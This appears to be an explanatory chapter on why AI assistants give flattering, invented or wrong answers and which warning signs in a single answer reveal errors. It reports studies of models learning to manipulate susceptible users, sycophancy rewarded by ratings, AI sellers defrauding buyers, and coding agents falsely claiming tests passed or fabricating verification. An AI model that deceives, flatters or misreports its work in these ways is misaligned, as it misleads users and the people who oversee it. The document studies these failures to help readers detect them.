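Later experiments suggest that the timing of ratings matters. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained AI assistants to advise simulated customers, for example on what to buy. Assistants trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to mislead customers about the products. The advice served customers better when they saw a simulated outcome of their choice before rating the advice. Seeing an outcome helps the rater judge whether the advice worked, but this is easier to arrange for a purchase than for the security of a shop's records.

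In research presented the same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when just 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A tester who isn't easily manipulated might therefore find nothing wrong.

Developers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. This training should make a model more reliable on such problems as long as the check covers everything that matters, which the two simple tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did not.

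### Agreement as a way to earn approval

Raters with false beliefs will mark some correct answers as wrong. If they are mistaken about a fifth of the questions and approve only answers that match their beliefs, a model that is always right gets 80 per cent approval, while one that always agrees with them gets 100 per cent. Like Prendergast's yes man, the model needs information about its judge's opinion, which users often include in the question.

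In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied the kind of ratings that developers use in training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which of two answers a rater would prefer. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this preference as one of three main explanations for language models' false statements.

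In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users too much. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

People who get sycophantic advice seem to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint whose later version *Science* appears to have published in March 2026, reports experiments on advice about conflicts with other people. Participants who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a non-sycophantic one, possibly because the sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet participants rated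 the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects were not confined to vulnerable or inexperienced users.

In the Toulouse experiment, by contrast, robots lost no business by naming the less likely colour, perhaps because people care less about the colour of a ball than about being right in an argument. The shop owner is somewhere between these cases, because she would rather hear that her records are safe and may be proud of having chosen the software.

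If users prefer agreement, the developer has a commercial interest in the same behaviour that the ratings reward, at least until customers find out how the advice has harmed them. OpenAI withdrew its update because the flattery was obvious. A model that only slightly favours the owner's opinion about her backups would attract fewer complaints.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model that never flattered users might still make up answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to two stages of training.

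In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays lack. If a fifth of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof turns the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The judge faces a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. Apart from two correction terms, which are often small,

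share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements that the judge misclassifies.

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the judge can do no better than guess at random. It is wrong half the time, so nearly every date the model produces for that birthday will be false.

The model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. In the second stage, developers try to make it more useful and often more truthful, but most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

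A penalty for errors can make guessing lower a model's expected score. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75 per cent. For example, two models might both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

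| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

A company that wants to lead the rankings has a reason to release a model that guesses when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including ones for science, mathematics and programming. It adds that rewarding long and confident answers encourages detailed fabrications, and that the problem gets worse when another AI model grades the answers.

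Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored. They expect little from adding a few special tests for hallucination, because most of the existing tests would still reward bluffing. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about a 10-euro cable does little harm, but if a false "your records are safe" does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should say it only when it is more than 99 per cent sure.

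For this to work, a model must be able to estimate roughly how likely its answers are to be correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are much simpler than a question about a shop's security. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. The proof doesn't rule out an honest model. A model that always says "I don't know" would be of little use, but it would make no false statements.

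### AI sellers in the repair market

The rewards discussed so far come from training, but companies can also use an AI system to sell something, and then its advice directly affects their income. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied this case using the market game from the 2011 experiment, with the same costs and value of a cure. This time the players traded for a single round, four sellers competed for four buyers, and a seller without customers earned nothing.

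The AI sellers were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Their instructions were to care only about maximising the payoff of the person they played for. Some had only the rules of the game, and others also had data from 300 earlier games between AI players or between people. Their buyers were people who knew they were dealing with AI. Other buyers played against human sellers.

| | Neither safeguard | Input verifiability | Liability |
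|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who approached a human seller | 66% | about two-thirds | 77–78% |
| Buyers who approached an AI seller | 44–50% | up to 67% | 77–78% |
| Efficiency with human sellers | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Efficiency with AI sellers | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |

Efficiency here is the combined income of buyers and sellers as a share of the highest possible, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2011.

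The buyers were right to distrust the AI sellers. With neither safeguard, the AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Only 15 to 20 per cent of human sellers chose to overcharge, and about 70 per cent didn't try to cheat anyone. When sellers were liable, buyers no longer had to worry about whether they would be cured, and they approached AI and human sellers equally often.

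With input verifiability, buyers put too much trust in the AI sellers that had data from games between people. These sellers charged 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, a markup of 2 on each. About 67 per cent of buyers approached them, and every one of those buyers got the cheap treatment. They paid 4 points for a treatment worth 5 on average, so they gained 1 point, when they could have had 1.6 by staying out of the market. Because the markups were equal, the sellers would have earned just as much by treating buyers honestly.

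In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI system, and most did. In half of the games, they could also choose its objective, such as maximising their own payoff, maximising the total for seller and buyer, or treating both fairly. With neither safeguard, telling buyers which objective each seller had chosen raised the share who approached a seller from 66 to 80 per cent and efficiency from 52 to 74 per cent. The share of buyers who chose an AI seller set to maximise the seller's own payoff fell from 53 to 11 per cent, while the share who chose one set to maximise the total rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

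Disclosure worked because buyers had better sellers to go to. When every AI seller was selfish, disclosing this cut the share of buyers who approached any seller from 70 to 56 per cent. Sellers earned most when the AI system was selfish and buyers didn't know it, so they can't be expected to volunteer the information. Buyers in the experiment could also rely on what they were told, but Erlei warns that without regulation every seller would claim to have a considerate AI system and the claims would soon be meaningless.

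In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, GPT-5.1, as both seller and buyer. Sellers given no objective still planned to cheat whenever they could. Objectives that included the buyer's payoff removed most of the fraud, although sellers that maximised the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all the AI buyers entered the market, but the sellers kept cheating. The buyers looked at the price and ignored what it implied about the seller's incentives. In one version, with selfish sellers whom buyers could recognise from round to round, the four buyers together averaged 55 points. They would have had 102 if they had never traded. A shop owner who uses an AI system to buy advice for her would therefore need to give it better instructions than these buyers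 had.

These results do not show that a deployed assistant cheats its users. In the games between AI systems, the models were told to pretend to be participants, so they may have treated fraud as a move in a game. In the first experiment with human buyers, Erlei told the AI sellers that real people's earnings were at stake, but also told them to care only about their own side's earnings. In both cases, the sellers had the correct diagnosis, had something to sell and could earn more by lying. An assistant that answers the owner's question about her records often has nothing to sell, and its main risk is being wrong. The experiments show more about what a seller could get such a system to do, and how readily these models complied, than about how that assistant would behave.

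### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a chatbot on people investing small sums of real money. Each participant decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3 per cent of the final value.

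Someone who invests 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units with fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with fund B, before any gains or losses. The index changes both amounts in the same proportion, so fund B is better whatever the market does. Someone who invests 40 units keeps 34.6 with fund A and 33.0 with fund B, so fund A is better. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. So there was always a right answer, but participants couldn't easily see it.

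The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, with instructions to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. In another version, participants learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Human advisers, most of them laypeople, earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

| Who gave the advice | Right choices when the adviser promoted the better fund | Right choices when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
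|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the bank, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay adviser | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64 per cent chose the right fund, so the chatbot could help people a good deal or leave them much worse off than if they had never asked. It also misled competent investors. Of those who invested at least 67 units, 88 per cent chose correctly on their own, but only 48 per cent did after a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The sample of professional advisers was small, so the chatbot's lead over them is uncertain.

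The model that gave the bad advice could tell which fund was better. When Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally, it was right in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases. A single instruction from whoever ran the chatbot was enough to make it recommend the worse fund to the investor.

Disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference, although disclosure had worked well in Erlei's market. Erlei's buyers learned the objective of each seller's AI system and could go to another seller. The bank's customers learned only that their choice would affect a bonus, not which choice would trigger it, and they had no other adviser.

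Participants rated the chatbot slightly higher when its advice was better. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with the first chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Training on these ratings would push a model toward better advice, but participants were still fairly satisfied with advice that cost them money.

### Who pays for wrong advice

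An AI system can't pay compensation, so a person or company has to bear the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's advice, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The customer also had an advantage over the shop owner, because he had a record of the advice and the airline's own website showed that it was wrong.

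A professional who passes on an AI system's answer remains responsible for it. In June 2023, the federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca* in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions invented by ChatGPT and then standing by them. The owner may therefore have a better claim if her technician consults a chatbot for her than if she consults it herself.

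Someone who uses a general chatbot directly has a contract with its provider. Under OpenAI's American terms of December 2024, users were not to rely on its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Courts may not enforce such limits in every case, and consumer law restricts them in many countries.

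The European Union is extending product liability to software, including AI systems, under Directive 2024/2853. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. They wouldn't help the shop owner, because her records are business data and a thief who copies them doesn't destroy or corrupt them.

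It is also unclear how far the directive covers bad advice, because its preamble says information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected product liability for a newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it meant minutes. A chatbot is software but its answers are information, so courts will have to decide which matters more. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

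Investors have more protection. Greubel and colleagues explain that under EU law, a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on a customer's circumstances would generally count as giving investment advice, and that the firm must act in the customer's best interests even if the advice is automated. In the United States, brokers can't satisfy the corresponding rule by disclosure alone, and the regulator has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but not to say whose interests it serves.

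Even under a favourable law, customers must show that the advice was wrong, which no buyer in Erlei's market had to do. Customers who never find out that they were badly advised can't take the adviser to court.

### What a thousand test questions can show

AI advisers are nevertheless arguably easier to trust than human ones, because researchers can test them many more times. To study overtreatment by dentists, Gottschalk and colleagues had to send a patient to 180 practices for one recommendation each. Greubel and colleagues could put their question to a model 1,000 times. In 1,000 answers, even an adviser that is wrong only once in a hundred would almost certainly make a mistake.

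The result is also useful to more people, because everyone who uses the same version of a model with the same instructions gets the same adviser. A consumer organisation could test it once for all of them, whereas a test of one dentist reveals little about the next. This uniformity also means that a mistake can reach every user, while a hundred technicians would probably make at least some different mistakes.

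The mechanic who finds a fault usually also sells the repair. An AI developer can instead charge a subscription that stays the same whatever the model recommends. But free services need other income. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. A user can't verify that promise from a single conversation, but an auditor could compare thousands of answers given with and without advertisements.

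Greubel and colleagues suggest a similar check for financial chatbots. If two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the customer with less money, the firm shouldn't recommend that one without recording a reason that applies to that customer. Regulators could search the chatbot's recommendations for violations without judging whether it meant to mislead anyone.

Such tests have to use the chatbot that customers get. The model that was right 99 per cent of the time became a bad adviser when its instructions changed, and a test of the model alone would not have shown this. Testers also have to repeat the tests after each update.

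To test an AI system on the shop owner's question, a testing organisation could set up a thousand imaginary shops, leave a backup folder open in half of them, and count how often the system calls an exposed shop safe. She couldn't run such a test herself, but she could look up the result. It would measure how well the system finds open backup folders, but not how well it finds faults the testers hadn't thought of.

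## Warning signs within a single AI answer

Testing an AI system on a thousand imaginary shops would show the owner how often it is wrong, but not whether the answer on her screen is wrong. She can look for signs of error in the answer itself, such as a citation to a guide that doesn't exist or a report of a successful test that nobody ran. A fault like this is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

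### How much a sign is worth

Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a certain sign appears in half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. The sign then appears in 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones. If a user sees it, the chance that her answer is wrong rises from 20 per cent to 10 / 18 = 56 per cent. If she doesn't see it, her answer is one of the other 82, of which 10 are wrong, so the chance falls to 12 per cent.

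The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the share of wrong answers that have it divided by the share of right answers that have it. Here the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so seeing the sign multiplies the odds of an error by 5, from 1:4 to 5:4. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, even if every wrong answer has it.

*GhostCite* (2026) shows that an AI model's rejection of a reference can be a nearly worthless warning sign. Thirteen models judged whether each of 100 references was valid, and half were not. The models were right only 38 per cent of the time on average, worse than tossing a coin. The most accurate model, ERNIE, caught all 50 bad references but also rejected 88 per cent of the good ones. A rejection by ERNIE therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.88, or about 1.1.

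What a sign means also depends on how good the adviser is. The table uses the sign with a ratio of 5.

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Chance of error if the sign appears | Chance of error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% | 12% |
| 5% | 21% | 3% |

As AI systems improve, more of the answers that look suspicious will turn out to be right.

Researchers have mostly counted how often AI answers contain a given fault. They have much less often compared right answers with wrong ones, which is necessary to calculate a likelihood ratio, so nobody knows the exact ratio for most of the signs below.

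### References that do not exist

A model that answers without searching the web writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, by producing words that are likely to come next. The reference can combine an invented title with the names of real researchers. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in an early study and found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were invented.

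Newer models still invent references when they have no search tool. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4 per cent of responses, the model named a paper that did not appear in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 per cent, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3 per cent of the references it gave were not in any of the indexes.

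The task may have been harder than most because, in 50 of the passages, the missing reference was a made-up one that had been published, so there may have been no suitable paper to find. The tests also ended in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Even when the models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they listed its authors correctly only 51.7 per cent of the time. When the list was wrong, they had usually got the first author right and made up the others. A reader who searched only for the title and first author would miss the made-up names.

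Access to the web reduces the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems, mostly search-equipped models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 13 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) of the web addresses cited had apparently never existed. These rates are now dated, and developers can lower them easily. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small program for testing links, confirmed dead links fell to less than 1 per cent of citations.

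The owner needs no expertise to click on a link or search for a title. But a dead link may only mean that a page has moved. Rao and colleagues looked up dead links from OpenAI's deep research tool in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found that about 65 per cent had once worked. The owner can use the same archive, though it doesn't hold every old page.

References with ordinary mistakes can also look invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) flagged 464 suspicious references in published papers on computing education, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. Because invented references are still rare in published papers, even a fairly good warning sign produces mostly false alarms there.

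### References that do not support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss of a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

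In some fields, AI answers now cite real sources that don't support the claim much more often than they invent references. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave biomedical research questions to AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps such as searching databases. Only 0.7 per cent of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a paper. Of the rest, 15.9 per cent led to a paper that didn't support the claim, according to an AI judge. With a judge from another model family, the figure was 10.6 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found the same pattern in 5,140 legal citations by 15 models. Only 1.6 per cent cited rules that didn't exist, while 45.2 per cent cited real rules that didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 did far better than most, citing the right rule 90.3 per cent of the time.

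In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports using web searches, then checked each citation in three ways.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

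A reader who clicks on a link and glances at the headline will find almost nothing wrong. The newer Claude model did worse than the older one, so a later release doesn't guarantee better citations. Anthropic and OpenAI have released more models since this test.

The last column may be too harsh. An AI judge did the checking, and Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. But they used the same method however much the models searched, and more searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. A long list of sources should therefore not reassure the owner.

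The owner can check one important claim by opening the cited page and searching for the number or name in question. If it isn't there, the claim may still be true, but she has no evidence for it yet. In one of Jeong's examples, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91 per cent effective and cited a study of eye disease. The figure was roughly correct, and the agent had named the right vaccine trial in its text.

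### Tests that nobody ran

An AI system can write "I tested this and it works" whether or not it has tested anything, and raters tend to like that claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to repair a database that was missing some tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every instruction it should have carried out, because each one began with a comment.

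Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This figure covers a collection of sessions, so it isn't an error rate for any one model. The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were unjustified after users challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success.

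Reports that admit a failure seem to be more reliable than those that claim the work is complete. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether AI systems could build other AI agents. The records did not support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required results in two trial cases, but the version it delivered differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true share of misleading ones could still be as high as 13 per cent.

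Developers report similar cases in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 card for that model, lists several. The model falsely claimed to be monitoring proposed changes to a program, and it made up a verification of which model a transcript came from. These individual incidents don't show how often the model makes false claims like these.

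Asking to see the test's output helps, but a model can invent that too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models frequently made up results as if they had run a program or database. When a request called for an ability the model didn't have, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything only 26.0 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview avoided it 84.8 per cent of the time, usually by admitting that it lacked the tool, so the older figure no longer describes the best models.

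Something the owner can open outside the conversation, such as a saved file or a web page that now loads, is better evidence than output pasted into the answer. Missing output is not very suspicious by itself, because an honest system may omit it to keep the answer short. A system can also do good work and still give a false report of it.

If a user can get the full record of what an agent did, another AI model can compare it with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both documents and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and 93 when they told it which kinds of fault to look for. ERNIE and the other models in *GhostCite* had no such record, and neither does a user who has only the chatbot's answer.

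### Contradictions and missing conditions

Asking the same question again can reveal contradictions that don't appear in one answer, but a single answer can also contradict itself. A model produces its text in sequence, and nothing guarantees that the last paragraph will agree with the first. A layperson can use this sign without knowing the subject, because two contradictory statements can't both be true.

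Readers do seem to use inconsistencies within an AI answer as a warning sign. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice and reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers contained noticeable inconsistencies. This finding is about readers' behavior and does not show how many right answers also contain inconsistencies.

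Some statements in an answer only seem to contradict each other. "Your database is encrypted" and "anyone can read your backup" may both be true, because they concern different copies of the records. The database's owner can ask how the two statements fit together, and the explanation may be more useful to her than either statement.

Missing conditions are harder to notice. Models learn from texts about many versions of a program and many countries' laws, so an answer may be correct for a different version or country than the user's. Most of the wrong answers that *AusClinBench* classified, for example, were outdated rules. A user can't spot this if the answer gives no date or version.

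People are also bad at noticing what an argument leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked participants to find errors in an AI model's reasoning and found that they rarely detected omissions. One possible reason is that readers fill the gap themselves without realising it. Participants who trusted the reasoning more also tended to find fewer errors (a correlation of −0.45).

Leaving out the version, country or date an answer applies to matters for software settings, prices, medical guidance and law. The user can ask for these details, then compare the reply with their own situation. Many correct answers omit them because they make no difference, as in instructions for plugging in a network cable.

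### A question the system did not ask

Whether the shop's records are secure depends on which software the owner uses, how she has set it up and where she keeps the backups. An answer given without these details relies on assumptions about them, and training that rewards complete answers does little to encourage clarifying questions.

Anthropic tests an easy version of this problem with requests that refer to a missing attachment or contain a blank the user forgot to fill in. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided making up the missing material 93.8 per cent of the time. The owner's question is harder because nothing in it is visibly missing. Among the failures of the later Claude Opus 4.8, thezvi lists incomplete solutions built on wrong assumptions.

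Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on medical advice in which members of the public who used leading AI models identified the right condition less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people who used their ordinary sources. This suggests that the conversation itself can go wrong. One plausible explanation is that people didn't know which details to mention and the models didn't ask for them.

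The system may have no need to ask questions if the owner has already described her set-up in detail. An answer can also handle uncertainty by covering each possibility, for example by explaining what to do if the backups are online and what to do if they are on a disk in the shop. A definite answer is worrying when it depends on a detail that she hasn't given and the system never asked for.

### Questions on which experts disagree

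An AI system can give a single firm answer to a question specialists have not settled. The texts it learned from may contain several positions, and a fluent summary of one of them looks the same as a statement of established fact.

Jeong's tests used unsolved medical questions for this reason. One was whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearing system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. To score well, an answer had to state that no such treatment had entered a trial for Alzheimer's and avoid claiming that any was proven. On the hardest questions, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed between 29 and 60 per cent of the time. The score also covered facts and citations, so a model could fail without sounding too certain.

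A layperson may not know that a question is open, but in medicine she can often find out. The British health body NICE publishes recommendations for further research, and the James Lind Alliance publishes lists of unanswered questions that patients and doctors consider important. If a question appears in either source and the AI system answers it without reservation, she should doubt the answer.

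An answer that doesn't mention a disagreement raises a false alarm if the disagreement isn't genuine. Someone who has read writing by the "merchants of doubt" on climate change might distrust a correct answer because it doesn't mention a controversy that hardly exists among climate scientists.

### Confidence, length and polish

How an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right, though many people judge by it. In February 2025, researchers put 250 medical questions to five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Experts considered 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers had designed the questions to provoke errors, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the error rate is weak evidence about current systems. But the chatbots sounded confident almost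 throughout, with few caveats and only two refusals. If nearly all answers sound confident, whether right or wrong, a confident tone barely changes the chance that an answer is right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can infer from an AI model's explanation. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves.

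The main measure was how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Participants scored 59 to 60 per cent, while the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75 to 78 per cent. These probabilities thus contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

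Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Participants did slightly worse with long explanations (54 per cent) than when they saw only the answer and the model's confidence in it (57 per cent), but the difference was too small to show that length did harm.

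A model's wording can become informative if someone matches it to the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting cases where the model wrote "I am not sure" when its probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Participants were then noticeably better at judging the answers. The models tested are now old. The experiment doesn't show whether a current chatbot's "I am sure" reflects its internal probability, and a user can't check this from one answer.

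People disagree about what a percentage beside an AI answer means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some users took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources had only small effects on what participants thought of the answer, and those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

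Polished writing is a less reliable sign of quality than it used to be. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* describes a study in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues of scientific papers that researchers had posted online before publication. Before ChatGPT, papers in more complex language were more likely to be accepted by a journal. In papers written with AI help, the relationship reversed, and polished, complex writing often accompanied work that journals didn't accept. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, but the change makes sense because sophisticated prose once took skill and effort, which better researchers were more likely to have put in. An AI system can now easily supply such prose for any paper, and technical vocabulary for any answer.

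In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience making charts asked ChatGPT to make some. Several said they trusted it because the charts looked clear, but they had missed design flaws in them. Even those who were sceptical of ChatGPT rarely checked its work.

### Warning labels

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The same notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help users tell which answers are wrong (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). It could still make users more careful in general, but Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses.

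Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and a second read only that the chatbot was AI. A third read a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

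The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. They did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The warnings may still have had a small benefit, because the margins of error for how right people felt include effects slightly larger than the smallest one the researchers considered important. The experiment was about flattery in personal matters, and a warning on technical advice might work differently.

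More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI system tended to fail. A notice that the system often overlooks backups would therefore be more useful to the shop owner than a notice that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues also found that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

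### An answer about the customer records

Suppose the owner asks a chatbot whether her customer records are secure and gets this answer:

> Your customer records are fully secure. The software protects all data with AES-256 encryption, as its security guide explains. I have checked your configuration and found no vulnerabilities. For extra safety, you could move your backups to a password-protected folder.

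The answer is confident and fluent, and "AES-256", the name of a widely used encryption method, sounds expert. None of this helps her. The other signs give her more to work with:

| Sign | What she finds | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The guide exists, but covers the main database and never mentions backups | Another page of the guide may cover them |
| Claimed test | The chatbot has no connection to her shop's system | None, unless she gave it her settings |
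| Contradiction | "Fully secure", yet the backups may be in a folder without a password | The last sentence may be routine advice |
| Missing condition | No software version or date | The encryption may be the same in every version |
| Missing question | It never asked where her backups are | She may have told it earlier |
| Divided experts | Does not apply, since no specialist thinks an open folder of customer records is safe | |

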